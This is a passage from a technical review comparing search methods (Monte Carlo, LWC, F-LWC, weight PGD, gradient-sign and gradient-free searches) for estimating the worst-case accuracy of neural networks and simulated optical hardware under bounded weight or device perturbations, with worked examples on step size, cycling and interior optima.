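The Monte Carlo run for VGG-16 comes to 218 days of computing and found an accuracy of 66.43%, while LWC found 0.06% in under three days. A ratio of running times understates the difference between these methods, because it suggests that Monte Carlo testing reaches the same result more slowly. On LeNet, Monte Carlo testing had lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points after 15 hours, and it would have completed about 230 draws in the time F-LWC takes.

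F-LWC was 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than weight PGD and found a lower accuracy on every network where both ran, though by only half a point on Tiny ImageNet. Weight PGD's accuracies were at or near chance, as Tsai and colleagues also found, probably because of the loss rather than too few steps.

The 2023 paper also claims a tenfold speedup over LWC when F-LWC takes larger steps, at some cost in precision.

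### LWC is not an exact reference

The LWC and F-LWC columns both give estimates of the worst-case accuracy, and for the ConvNet the F-LWC estimate is lower. F-LWC found a perturbation that leaves 1.51% of answers correct, while the one LWC found leaves 4.27%. If both perturbations respect the bound, as Yan and colleagues state, the worst-case accuracy is at most 1.51%, and the LWC estimate is too high by at least 2.76 percentage points.

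Chance in training is unlikely to explain F-LWC's lower result on ConvNet. The 2022 paper averages LWC's results over three copies of each network, trained from different random starting weights. For ConvNet the standard deviation is 0.33 points, and F-LWC's result is more than eight standard deviations below LWC's average. On LeNet, LWC came out ahead by 3.96 points, but its standard deviation is 3.70, so the advantage could easily disappear with other copies. F-LWC's results are reported without any measure of spread, and it isn't clear whether they come from the same trained copies.

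Yan and colleagues attribute the ConvNet result to tuning. They write that LWC needs a lot of tuning, and that its figures, which they kept unchanged from the 2022 paper for consistency, may not be the best obtainable. F-LWC has little to tune, so its best result is easier to find.

The explanation is plausible. LWC has three settings per network, while F-LWC needs only a step size. The published values of c vary by a factor of ten million, Adam's learning rate by a factor of 100 and the number of iterations by a factor of 50. If c really was changed only in powers of ten, the best permitted value could be several times larger than the one used, and the search would have left part of the allowed perturbation unused. Better tuning still wouldn't make LWC exact, because the loss of a deep network has many local minima and gradient descent can stop in any of them, whatever the value of c.

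Yan and colleagues use F-LWC to choose the settings of their protective training methods, then report final accuracies from LWC, which they call more precise. For ConvNet, this means reporting a worst-case accuracy of 4.27% even though the faster search had already reached 1.51%. Running both and reporting the lower number would be safer, and would take about one and a half times as long as running LWC alone.

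### What the LWC times include

Yan and colleagues say they developed F-LWC mainly because LWC has to repeat its optimisation for every trial value of c. A binary search with eight trials should make LWC many times slower than F-LWC, but the measured difference is only a factor of two. We can use the published numbers to check roughly whether LWC's reported running time includes the binary search.

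LWC's iteration counts range from 10 to 500, and each iteration is probably a full pass through the dataset. An Adam update moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, so 500 updates at LeNet's learning rate of 0.00001 would move a weight by at most about 0.005. But the 2022 paper shows many of LeNet's weights moved by the full 0.03, so an iteration must contain several updates.

The Monte Carlo times show how fast the hardware is. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 100,000 draws took 5,400 minutes, or 3.24 seconds per draw. Each draw presumably runs the 10,000 test images through the network once. A pass of LWC uses the training set, which is five times larger, and computing a gradient as well as the scores takes about three times as long as computing the scores alone, so a pass should take about 49 seconds. Twenty passes should take about 16 minutes, compared with the reported 20 minutes.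 The same calculation for all six networks gives the following estimates.

| Network and dataset | LWC passes | Estimated minutes for one value of c | Reported minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 500 | 81 | 5.5 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 16 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 86 | 60.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 10 | 1,780 | 2,880 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 10 | 2,410 | 3,820 |

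For the four larger networks, the reported time is within a factor of two of the estimate for a single optimisation. The estimates for LeNet and ConvNet are far too high, probably because loading images and drawing random errors take up most of the time for a Monte Carlo draw when the network is tiny. None of the reported times is long enough for a search over several values of c. If LWC searched on the smaller test sets instead, the times for the larger networks would allow between 6 and about 40 trials, a spread that is hard to explain. The reported times therefore most likely cover one optimisation with c already chosen.

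In that case, LWC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 takes about 60 minutes in total with three trials and 160 with eight, compared with 9.5 for F-LWC, so F-LWC would be 6 to 17 times as fast. For someone who already has a good c from a similar network, it would be only twice as fast.

### Cost in passes through the data

Counting passes through the data measures the work of a search on any hardware, whereas minutes on a 2017 graphics card are of little use for planning a search today. A forward pass computes the scores. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes the slopes for all weights at once. In each layer, it does two multiplications of about the same size as the one in the forward pass, one for the slopes of the weights and one for the slopes used in the previous layer. A forward and a backward pass together therefore take about as much computation as three forward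 passes. Taking the sign and updating the weights adds almost nothing.

F-LWC seems to have made nine or ten passes on each dataset, judging by LWC's times. If LWC's 20 passes on CIFAR-10 took 20 minutes, each pass took one minute, so F-LWC's 9.5 minutes would correspond to nine or ten passes. On Tiny ImageNet, a pass takes three minutes, which gives the same estimate. Ten passes would mean a step size of 0.003, though Yan and colleagues don't state theirs.

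The next table compares the methods on the same dataset, leaving out the final measurement of accuracy.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 100,000 draws | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Weight PGD, 200 steps | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| LWC, 20 passes, eight values of c | 160 | 160 | 480 |
| LWC, 20 passes, c already known | 20 | 20 | 60 |
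| F-LWC, 30 steps | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| F-LWC, 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 30 |

F-LWC saves time by taking few steps and by not needing to search for c. Using the sign saves no computation, but it saves some memory, because Adam stores two running averages for every weight and a plain sign step stores none. A 30-step F-LWC takes longer than a single 20-pass LWC optimisation. For the ImageNet classifiers, where LWC used only 10 passes, a 10-step F-LWC would take as long as LWC with a known c.

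The backward pass makes all the gradient methods much faster than trial and error. Without it, a program could estimate the slopes by changing one weight at a time, but a single step would then take a million forward passes for a network with a million weights.

### Newer measurements

The most recent comparison of how much computation a search takes is by Roy and colleagues. In October 2026, they searched for the most damaging settings of a simulated optical processor, adjusting 32 hardware settings, such as the alignment of a lens, rather than individual weights. They measure computation in evaluations, each of which runs 64 test examples through the model with one choice of settings.

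The gradient search takes 30 sign steps and clips to the permitted range after each one. The first 15 steps are a quarter of the permitted deviation, and the rest are 0.08 of it. Started near the centre of the range, the search was the strongest single method on three of the four tasks for models trained on randomly varied hardware. It reached 97% to 100% of the highest error that any method found. Sampling a thousand random devices reached 42% to 71% across all four tasks. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients, reached 73% to 90% after 1,200 evaluations and was still improving.

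One such gradient search needs 31 forward and 30 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 91 evaluations. That is one-eleventh of the compute needed for the thousand random devices and one-thirteenth of that for a CMA-ES run. Differential evolution, another gradient-free method, took 3,328 evaluations per run, or 37 times as much compute as the gradient search. It was still competitive, and either it or the gradient search found the worst device for 96 of the 100 models trained on varied hardware. For 13 of 20 models trained without such variation, a search that flips one setting at a time between its extremes did better than both.

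Gradient-free methods can be competitive here because there are only 32 settings. Roy and colleagues gave differential evolution a population of eight candidates per setting, or 256 in total. By the same rule, a network with a million weights would need eight million perturbed copies before the first round of improvement. The time for a sign step grows only in proportion to the time it takes to run the network.

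As of December 2026, no one appears to have timed a worst-case weight search on a language model. Qin and colleagues restated the 2022 findings in March 2026 without new running times. Work on larger models for analog memory studies random errors rather than worst-case ones. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), which concerns models that send each input through only some of their parts, treats programming error as Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. *Beyond Autoregression* reports that language models that generate text by gradual denoising withstand 1.4 to 3 times more weight noise, based on measurements with a cluster of 16 analog chips.

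The pass counts allow an estimate of the time saved. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, and a backward pass takes about four. For a model with 8 billion weights and a test set of a million tokens, 30 sign steps need about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A current accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish them in an hour, whereas 100,000 Monte Carlo draws would take it 46 days. The search also has to store the gradient and ΔW alongside the weights, which takes roughly three times the memory of the weights alone. These time and memory requirements are modest by the standards of language-model research, so they alone don't explain the missing measurements.

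## How does the step size change the estimate?

A gradient-sign search with step size η needs ε/η steps to go from zero perturbation to the bound ε, so doubling η halves the running time. But with larger steps, the search recomputes the gradient less often and can move a weight well past the point where its gradient changes sign, so the accuracy it finds may be further above the worst case. Smaller steps usually lower the accuracy found, though not always, and they can help more if the search runs for more than ε/η steps.

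### How far a weight can travel

With ε = 0.03 and η = 0.001, a weight can reach the bound in 30 steps only if its slope keeps the same sign throughout. If no slope changes sign, the search ends at a corner of the box, which a single step of 0.03 would have reached in a thirtieth of the time. The extra steps change the result only when some slopes change sign along the way.

Suppose one weight's slope reverses after 10 steps. By then the weight has moved to 0.010, and the remaining 20 steps carry it back through zero to −0.010. Reaching the bound of −0.030 would take another 20 steps, or 50 in all. A smaller step size doesn't solve this. With 300 steps of 0.0001 and a reversal after 100, the weight still ends at −0.010.

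*Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) requires the number of steps K times the step size η to be at least ε. One step changes any weight by at most η, and clipping never moves a weight further from its starting value, so K steps can move it by at most Kη. If Kη is less than ε, the search can't reach the edge of the box and in effect tests the smaller bound Kη. For example, 20 steps of 0.001 test a bound of only 0.02.

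Taking only the minimum number of steps leaves none to make up for a reversal. Zhang and colleagues build a training method on this search, in which they usually set the step size to 1.5ε/K, so that a weight can travel 1.5 times the distance to the bound. In the example above, this gives 45 steps, and the weight ends at −0.025. With 3ε/η steps, any weight could recover fully from a single reversal in the first third of the search, because crossing the whole box takes 2ε/η steps, but the running time would triple.

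### Two weights that affect each other

Slopes change during a search because the effect of one weight depends on the others. The smallest example has two weights. Let a and b be their changes, measured in multiples of ε so that each must stay between −1 and 1, and suppose that the loss rises by

0.12a + 0.08b − ab.

The slope for a is 0.12 − b, and the slope for b is 0.08 − a, so raising either weight lowers the other's slope. With one weight fixed, the expression is linear in the other, so its maximum is at a corner. The values at the four corners are −0.80 at (1, 1), 1.04 at (1, −1), 0.96 at (−1, 1) and −1.20 at (−1, −1), so the true maximum is 1.04.

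Both slopes are positive at the start, so a single step of 1 leads to (1, 1). The straight-line prediction is a rise of 0.20, but the loss falls by 0.80.

With steps of 0.25, the first step leads to (0.25, 0.25), where the slopes are both negative (−0.13 and −0.17), so the second step returns to (0, 0). The third and fourth steps repeat the first two, and the search ends where it began, with a rise of 0. More steps would repeat the same cycle.

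With steps of 0.05, the search reaches (0.10, 0.10) after two steps. The slope for a is still positive there, at 0.02, but the slope for b is now −0.02, so from then on a rises and b falls. After 20 steps the search is at (1, −0.8), where the loss has risen by 0.856. Projection then holds a at its limit while four more steps bring b to −1, where the rise in loss reaches its maximum of 1.04.

The table adds three other step sizes. All the rows except the last use exactly enough steps to cover a distance of 1.

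| Step size | Steps | End point (a, b) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | −0.80 |
| 0.25 | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (1, −0.8) | 0.856 |
| 0.0625 | 16 | (0.125, 0.125) | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 20 | (1, −0.8) | 0.856 |
| 0.03125 | 32 | (1, −0.8125) | 0.868 |
| 0.05, with projection | 24 | (1, −1) | 1.04 |

Ten steps of 0.1 do far better than 16 steps of 0.0625. Both searches start along the diagonal, where a and b are equal, and leave it only if they land between 0.08 and 0.12, where the two slopes have opposite signs. The search with steps of 0.1 lands there on its first step. The search with steps of 0.0625 moves from 0.0625 to 0.125, where both slopes are negative, and then goes back. Steps smaller than 0.04 always land in that range, but larger steps do so only if a multiple of the step size happens to fall there.

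Shrinking the step further can't make up for stopping too early. Even with infinitesimally small steps, b first rises to 0.08, and the remaining 0.92 of travel then takes it only to −0.84, where the loss is 0.893. Reaching −1 takes a total travel of 1.16, which a search with 1.5ε/η steps would allow.

### How far one step can fall short

The bound on the one-step error that Sun and colleagues proved, described earlier, can now be derived in a few lines. Zhang and colleagues, who include all five researchers behind the original result, print the proof with its constants. It makes two assumptions about the loss inside the box:

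- The loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. It then never lies below its straight-line prediction. If S is the sum of the absolute slopes, the sign step must raise the loss by at least εS.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. No perturbation can then beat its own straight-line prediction by more than L/2 times its squared length. The prediction is at most εS, and the squared length is at most kε², which is that of a corner when all k weights may move.

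Dividing the second limit by the first gives

largest possible rise ÷ rise from one step ≤ 1 + Lkε / (2S).

Since S/k is the average absolute slope, this is the ratio given earlier. The published theorem uses G, the length of the gradient, instead of S. Its bound, 1 + Lkε/(2G), is looser because G is never larger than S.

The straight-line rise grows in proportion to ε and the allowance for curvature in proportion to ε², so doubling ε doubles the possible excess as a fraction of the rise. A smaller gradient also increases this fraction, because it reduces the rise but not the allowance. The distance to a corner grows with the square root of the number of weights, so changing each of a million weights by 0.003 moves the network a distance of 3.

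In the tighter form of the bound, adding weights leaves the ratio unchanged if their slopes are as large as the others and L stays the same, because S then grows in proportion to k. The ratio gets worse if the added weights have small slopes, because each adds a full ε² to the squared length and almost nothing to S. In the looser form, the excess grows like √k even when all slopes are equal.

The two-weight example shows that the formula can fail when the loss is not convex. There L is 1, S is 0.2 and k is 2, so for ε = 1 the formula limits the largest rise to six times the one-step rise. The true maximum rise of 1.04 is within the smoothness limit of 1.2, but the guarantee from convexity fails because the term −ab curves downwards along the diagonal and the step lowers the loss. For the same function with ε below 0.08, however, a single step reaches the worst corner.

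The argument also applies to each small step, with η in place of ε. Each step of a ten-step search therefore has about a tenth of the possible excess, as long as the slopes haven't shrunk. But steps that are each nearly optimal within their own small box may not lead to the worst point of the large box. In the example, b has to end at −1 to reach the worst point, but the best first step raises it.

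### One step against many on real networks

Zhang and colleagues tested a one-step search and a multi-step search on the same trained networks. The one-step search is Sun and colleagues' gradient-sign corruption. The multi-step search starts from zero perturbation and goes through the data once. After every mini-batch, it takes a sign step and clips the perturbation to the bound.

The table shows every case in which both searches used the same bound and all weights could change. VOC is an object-detection dataset scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

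| Network and task | Bound ε | Unperturbed | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 (accuracy, %) | 0.00005 | 94.5 | 81.0 | 62.6 |
| Detector based on ResNet-101, VOC (precision) | 0.00005 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Detector based on ResNet-101, VOC (precision) | 0.0001 | 74.9 | 52.0 | 43.6 |
| Transformer, English–Vietnamese (BLEU) | 0.0005 | 30.64 | 30.03 | 6.66 |

On CIFAR-10, the one-step search finds an accuracy drop of 13.5 points, and the multi-step search finds 31.9. The gap is wider for the translation model, which one step barely affects and many steps make almost useless. Part of the reason is that the multi-step score drops sharply just above a bound of 0.0004, where it was still 29.84. But the one-step search doesn't match that multi-step damage at any bound tested. At 0.002, four times the bound used in this comparison, it still leaves a score of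 18.84.

For German–English translation, the two searches have no bound in common, but they reach similar scores at different bounds. The multi-step search lowers the score to 24.89 at a bound of 0.0005, while the one-step search requires a bound of 0.002 to lower it to 24.66. The one-step search alone would therefore suggest that this model tolerates perturbations about four times larger than it does.

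The multi-step search does more damage than a single step based on the whole dataset, and it needs little extra computation. Both methods make one pass over the data. The single-step method adds up the gradient over the whole pass before taking its step, while the multi-step search takes a step after each mini-batch. With the batch size of 128 that Zhang and colleagues used to train the CIFAR-10 network, a pass over the 50,000 training images gives 391 steps.

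On VOC at the smaller bound, the one-step search did better by 1.5 points. This may be chance, since Zhang and colleagues repeated only the measurements without perturbation. Mini-batches may also explain it. Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on one image at a time, and if the multi-step search did the same, it took about 5,000 steps, each based on a single image. A weight whose slope changes sign randomly from image to image would then move up about as often as down. Although its steps add up to 1.5ε, it would typically end only about 0.02ε from its starting value. The one-step search moves the same weight by the full ε, in the direction given by its slope over the whole dataset. At a very small bound the slopes hardly change, so using the whole bound may matter more than recomputing them. At twice the smaller bound, the multi-step search was ahead by 8.4 points, which fits this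 explanation.

The total travel, Kη, also determines which weights reach the bound. If a fraction q of the steps push a weight one way and the rest push it back, its net movement is (2q − 1)Kη. With a total travel of exactly ε, a weight reaches its limit only if every step pushes it the same way. With 1.5ε, 83% of the steps must agree, and with 5ε, 60%. Larger totals are common in attacks on images. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small classifiers of clothing pictures with 20 steps of 0.25ε, a total of 5ε, and the loss levelled off before the last step. Those attacks perturbed inputs rather than weights, and each picture had its own perturbation, so a mini-batch couldn't pull it in different directions.

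A program that updates after every mini-batch must base the step size on the number of updates, not the number of passes. For a bound of 0.03 and one pass of 391 mini-batches, the 1.5ε rule gives a step of about 0.000115. Rounding also limits how small the step can be. For 5,000 steps and a bound of 0.00005, the rule gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Adding such a step directly to a weight in that range leaves the weight unchanged, however many times the program repeats it. The program can avoid this by accumulating ΔW separately and adding it to the weights only when computing the scores.

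### F-LWC's trade-off between time and precision

Yan and colleagues say that F-LWC's step size trades precision for speed. Their evidence is a single curve for ConvNet on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.03. It plots the accuracy found against running times of up to about three minutes, and they conclude that the estimate remains reasonably accurate when time is short. They don't list the step sizes or accuracies behind the curve, or define "reasonably accurate".

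The claimed tenfold speedup over LWC appears to be based on the same curve. LWC took 6.0 minutes on ConvNet, so a tenfold speedup would mean 0.6 minutes. F-LWC took five times that long, 3.0 minutes, to find an accuracy of 1.51%.

The reported times give a rough idea of the number of steps. On ConvNet, LWC made 100 passes over the data in 6.0 minutes. If a pass of F-LWC takes as long, its 3.0-minute run made 50 passes with steps of 0.0006, and its 0.6-minute run made ten passes with steps of 0.003. On ResNet-18, F-LWC seems to have made only nine or ten passes for its main result, which was already twice as fast as LWC. Running ten times as fast as LWC there would leave two passes, with steps of 0.015. Even if ten steps are enough for ConvNet, two may not be enough for a deeper network.

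However, deeper networks may lose much of their accuracy in fewer steps. A single step of 0.01 reduced the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 to chance (10%), so a coarse search may be enough to show that such a network fails at a bound of 0.03. It probably takes a finer search to tell whether its worst-case accuracy is 10% or close to zero.

Large steps also restrict where the weights can end. With ten steps of 0.003, a weight whose slope is never exactly zero can end at only 11 values, spaced 0.006 apart. With a single step, it can end only at the upper or lower limit. In the perturbation that LWC found for LeNet, about 65% of the weights had either not moved or moved by the full 0.03, and the rest lay in between. A single step can't reproduce that pattern, though some perturbation that moves every weight to one of its limits may lower accuracy just as much.

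The 2026 summary by Qin and colleagues has no step-size measurements either, so the ConvNet curve appears to be the only one published for F-LWC.

### When a fixed step goes round in circles

The search with steps of 0.25 in the two-weight example returned to its starting point and then repeated itself. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that this happens often in attacks on images. Each step depends only on the current perturbation, so a search that returns to an earlier perturbation repeats everything that followed it. Their program stores a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and stops when one recurs. It therefore reports the same accuracy as the full search in less time.

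They attacked 12 image classifiers, all trained to resist such attacks, with up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 per image. Stopping at the first repeat saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight classifiers, 42% and 46% on two others, and less than 2% on the last two. On the first eight, half of the images that withstood the attack had produced a cycle within 33 to 88 steps, depending on the classifier. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps.

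Most cycles probably arise at the boundary of the box. Suppose one pixel is at its limit and another does the most damage at 0.6 of its limit. With steps of a quarter of the limit, the second pixel moves from 0.5 to 0.75, its slope reverses, and it moves back. It can alternate between these values forever, missing 0.6 by 0.1 or 0.15. Doldo and colleagues often saw cycles of length two, and cycles of length four or more were much more common on small pictures than on ImageNet. They saw no cycles in the interior of the box, although the two-weight example has one there, and suggest this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies close to its boundary.

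Shrinking the step during the search would let such a pixel settle closer to its best value. Auto-PGD, a widely used attack on images, adapts its step size and adds momentum, partly to avoid cycles. Doldo and colleagues compared it with the fixed step on seven classifiers of small images. The fixed step found a lower accuracy on five of them, and on four of those the difference was 7 to 11 points. These differences are surprisingly large for two searches that use the same gradients, especially since restarting the fixed-step search from new random points improved its result by less than half a point. A fault in how Auto-PGD ran on those four models could explain them. On the other three classifiers the two methods were within 1.3 points of each other, so the comparison gives no strong reason to prefer either.

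All of this evidence concerns inputs, and it applies only in part to weights. F-LWC's description implies that its search stops after ε/η steps. Such a search can't get stuck at the edge of the box, because no weight reaches the edge before the last step. A longer search, such as weight PGD, can. An exact cycle also requires the gradient to be the same each time the search returns to a point. This holds when every step uses the whole dataset, but with mini-batches in random order the gradients differ. The search then never repeats exactly, although individual weights can still move back and forth across the point where their slopes change sign.

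A sensible check for a weight search is to run it with several step sizes η, give each run about 1.5ε/η steps with projection, and keep the lowest accuracy found. Runs with steps of ε/10 and ε/30 take 60 passes in total. If the smaller step finds much more damage, an even smaller one is worth trying. The search may still be stuck even when the smaller step finds no more damage. In the two-weight example, halving the step from 0.25 to 0.125 and again to 0.0625 leaves the rise in loss below 0.01, but a third halving brings it to 0.868.

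## When does the search miss the most damaging perturbation?

A gradient-sign search misses the most damaging perturbation when the gradients it follows are zero, when they change as other weights move, or when they come from a different loss or dataset than the one used for scoring. A miss can be detected only when another search finds a more damaging perturbation of the same network. Few such comparisons exist for weights, and the clearest one shows weight PGD stopping at chance accuracy. For the other causes, the best measurements come from Roy and colleagues, who simulated optical hardware and ran five kinds of search on every model.

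### Five searches on 120 optical models

Each model is a neural network that predicts the solution of a physics problem. In each of its four layers, simulated light passes through lenses and a programmable mask, whose pixels serve as weights. Eight hardware settings per layer can deviate from their intended values: the mask's horizontal and vertical shift, the focus, two tilts, the leakage of light between neighbouring pixels, the contrast between the mask's brightest and darkest levels, and the phase of a reference beam. Each of the 32 settings has its own limits, so the permitted combinations form a box, as they do for perturbed weights. The limits are representative values, not measurements of real hardware.

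The score is the model's prediction error as a percentage of the true answer, so the worst device has the highest error. The 120 models cover four tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. The tasks are seepage through a porous material, swirling flow, flow in a closed cavity with a moving lid, and flow in a heat exchanger. Five training methods use randomly chosen settings from the box, which gives 100 models trained on varied hardware. The sixth keeps all the settings at the centre of the box and varies only small random errors in the masks, which gives the other 20.

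| Search | How it works | Evaluations per model |
|---|---|---|
| Random corners | Puts every setting at a random extreme | 200 |
| Coordinate ascent | Starts from the best random corner, flips one setting at a time and restarts after a round without gain | 1,024 |
| Differential evolution | Recombines the members of a population of devices | 3 runs of 3,328 |
| CMA-ES | Draws trial devices around a moving centre and adapts the spread | 4 runs of 1,200 |
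| Gradient-sign search | Takes 30 sign steps and clips to the box after each | 8 runs of 31 |

The step sizes given earlier (0.25, then 0.08) are fractions of the distance from the centre of the box to a limit. They let a setting move up to 4.95 times that distance in total, enough to cross the box twice. One run starts from the centre with a random jitter of up to 0.05 per setting, and three start from random points. The other four start from the best devices from differential evolution, coordinate ascent, the random corners and a separate set of 1,000 random devices.

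Each search chose its worst device on 64 test examples, and Roy and colleagues then measured that device's error on the remaining examples. In all 120 models, the worst device from the searches had 1.06 to 2.71 times the error of the worst of 1,000 random devices (median 1.63). On 24 of the models, random sampling used as many evaluations as all the searches combined (16,256), and the searches' worst device still had 1.21 to 2.26 times the error of the worst random one. On four models, the worst of 100,000 random devices had only 47% to 68% of the error of the searches' worst device.

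The next table shows how often each run found the worst device for the 100 models trained on varied hardware. Every column except the last is a gradient-sign search.

| Task | From the jittered centre | From a random point | From another method's best device | Coordinate ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous material | 23 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Swirling flow | 21 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cavity | 4 | 3 | 17 | 1 |
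| Heat exchanger | 12 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

The run from the jittered centre found the highest error most often on three tasks. On those tasks, its error averaged 0.97 to 1.00 of the highest found, so it usually came close even when it didn't find the highest. On the cavity task, it found the highest error only 4 times out of 25, and no single method dominated.

For the 20 models trained at the centre of the box, coordinate ascent found the worst device in 13. In the other seven, a gradient-sign search found it by starting from the result of coordinate ascent or differential evolution. These models' errors rose to between 3.7 and 39.9 times their value at the centre. In the four models also tested at extra random corners, the most damaging corner gave an error within 3% of the one found by search. A method that tries only corners has an advantage when the worst device is at or near one.

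These results concern 32 device settings, not millions of weights. The reference is the best result any search found, not a proven maximum. Differential evolution and CMA-ES were still improving when their budgets ran out, and the one attempt to prove an upper limit gave a useless value for the full box. A search that scores 1.00 therefore did at least as well as the others but may still have missed the worst device.

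In a pilot experiment closer to a weight search, Roy and colleagues used an older version of the simulator and treated the random errors of individual mask pixels as a box with 2.88 million dimensions. Twenty random draws raised one model's error from 2.01% to at most 2.10%, while a gradient search raised it to 48.9%. They ran no other search on this problem, so the pilot shows how much random testing can miss in millions of dimensions, but not how much a gradient search misses.

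### A start where the gradient vanishes

In the optical simulator, the gradient with respect to a mask's shift is zero when the shift is exactly zero. A gradient-sign search that starts at the centre of the box therefore never moves the eight shift settings, however harmful a shift might be. This is partly why the searches in the pilot returned devices with perfectly aligned masks. The jitter in the main study removed the problem. Most of the shifts still ended close to zero on three of the tasks, so well-aligned masks probably did the most damage there.

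F-LWC starts from exactly zero perturbation, so it could fail in the same way, although no one seems to have measured this on weights. This is most likely to happen in a unit that outputs zero whenever its weighted sum of inputs is negative, as in most image classifiers. If the sum is negative for every picture, small changes to the incoming weights leave the output at zero, so the slopes of those weights are zero. The slopes of the outgoing weights are also zero, because those weights multiply an output of zero. A sign step therefore moves none of the unit's incoming or outgoing weights.

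Suppose such a unit has two inputs, both equal to 1, and a weighted sum of −0.02. Raising both incoming weights by the full bound of 0.03 brings the sum to 0.04 and switches the unit on, so its outgoing weights can then do damage. A search that starts at zero perturbation misses this unless changes in earlier layers happen to switch the unit on first. A jitter of 0.05ε adds at most 0.003 to the sum, too little to switch the unit on. A start drawn at random from the whole box switches it on 22% of the time.

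Zero slopes might explain some of the weights that LWC left unmoved in LeNet, since Adam also leaves a weight where it is if its slope has always been zero. Yan and colleagues found that the search moved more of the weights in the convolutional layers and the last layer than in the layers between, and they suggest that the convolutional and last layers matter more for accuracy. The published results can't separate the two explanations.

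### Weights that interact

A search can also stop at a peak that isn't the highest one. Tsai and colleagues point out that the loss can have several peaks within the box, which makes the worst-case loss hard to compute exactly even for a single example.

The two-weight function used earlier to illustrate step sizes, 0.12a + 0.08b − ab, has two peaks. The higher is 1.04 at the corner (1, −1), and the lower is 0.96 at the opposite corner (−1, 1). At (−1, 1) the slope is −0.88 for a and 1.08 for b. Following either slope would push that weight past its limit, so a sign search stays there. Coordinate ascent also stays there, because reaching the higher peak requires flipping both weights at once, and flipping only a lowers the value to −0.80 while flipping only b lowers it to −1.20.

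With enough very small steps, the starting point determines which peak the search reaches. Starts with b − a below 0.04 lead to the corner with the higher peak, and these fill about 52% of the box. A single random start therefore ends at the lower peak almost half the time, but five independent starts all do so only about 2.6% of the time. The two peaks here differ little in height, but in a real network nobody knows how many peaks there are or how much they differ.

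Roy and colleagues tested how well a sum of separate effects predicts the damage. They moved each setting by 0.05 in both directions while keeping the others at the centre, extended the more harmful effect in a straight line to the limit, and added up all 32 effects. This local linear estimate would equal the true maximum if each effect were linear and independent of the others. It was between 0.27 and 1.79 times the error the searches found. At the low end, the settings together did far more damage than the slopes at the centre predicted. At the high end, effects levelled off or cancelled each other, or the searches missed some of the damage.

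The estimate can't separate interactions between settings from the nonlinear effects of individual settings. The pilot gives some indication of their relative sizes. Pairs of settings in different layers accounted for 48% of the total size of the second-order effects in one model and 71% in another. Weights in different layers multiply each other in the same way, so similar interactions are likely in ordinary networks.

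Random sampling gives a second test of whether effects simply add up. Suppose the error is e₀ + g₁z₁ + … + g_D z_D, where each setting z lies between −1 and 1 and all the slopes have the same size g. The worst device then exceeds the average by Dg. A random device has a standard deviation of g√(D/3), and the worst of N random devices is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. The ratio of the two excesses is

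√(3D / (2 ln N)).

For 32 settings and 1,000 random devices, the formula gives a ratio of 2.64, and unequal slopes would make it smaller. In the models trained on varied hardware, the measured ratio ranged from 2.0 to 5.4. The formula is approximate, but ratios as high as 5.4 suggest that the settings reinforce each other. For a million weights and 100,000 random draws, the formula gives a ratio of about 360.

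Small steps let a sign search change direction when an interaction between weights reverses a slope, but the search can still end at a peak that isn't the highest. With larger steps, it can also oscillate without making progress, as in the earlier examples.

### Worst points away from the corners

A one-step search always ends at a corner of the box, as long as no slope is exactly zero. In a network without nonlinear units, some corner always gives the smallest margin of one picture over one rival class. This is because the margin changes linearly with each weight when the others are fixed, so each weight can be moved to one of its limits without increasing the margin. This argument fails for networks with nonlinear units and for datasets with more than one picture.

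Suppose a dataset has two pictures with two possible labels, and only one weight can change. Let a be its change in multiples of ε, from −1 to 1. The first picture's margin is 0.2 − a and the second's is a − 0.4, so the unperturbed network gets the first right and the second wrong. Between a = 0.2 and a = 0.4, the network gets both wrong, so the worst-case accuracy is 0%. But the accuracy is 50% at both corners, a = −1 and a = 1.

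A search that takes steps of 0.25 in a to lower the cut-off margin stops at a = 0.25, because both margins are negative there and the surrogate loss is flat. A search that takes a single full step goes to a = 1 and reports 50% accuracy.

Roy and colleagues found the same kind of interior point on a larger scale. They examined six searched devices in detail, two for each task except the cavity. All six had the least leakage between mask pixels and the lowest contrast that the box allows, but 46 of their 48 shift settings lay within 0.05 of zero, the middle of their range. In this simulator, any shift blurs the mask. These models had trained on imperfect hardware and seem to do worst when the mask is sharp, so testing only the most degraded devices would have missed the problem. The pattern depends partly on how the simulator handles shifts. A more detailed simulator reproduced it for the heat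 exchanger, but for only one in three seeds on the porous-material task.

The error found by trying only corners, relative to the error the search found, varied widely across models. With 16,256 random corners tried per model, 8 of 24 models had a corner whose error was within 10% of what the search found. On four heat-exchanger models, the most damaging corner reached only 53% to 66% of it. A targeted search over corners might have done better than random sampling.

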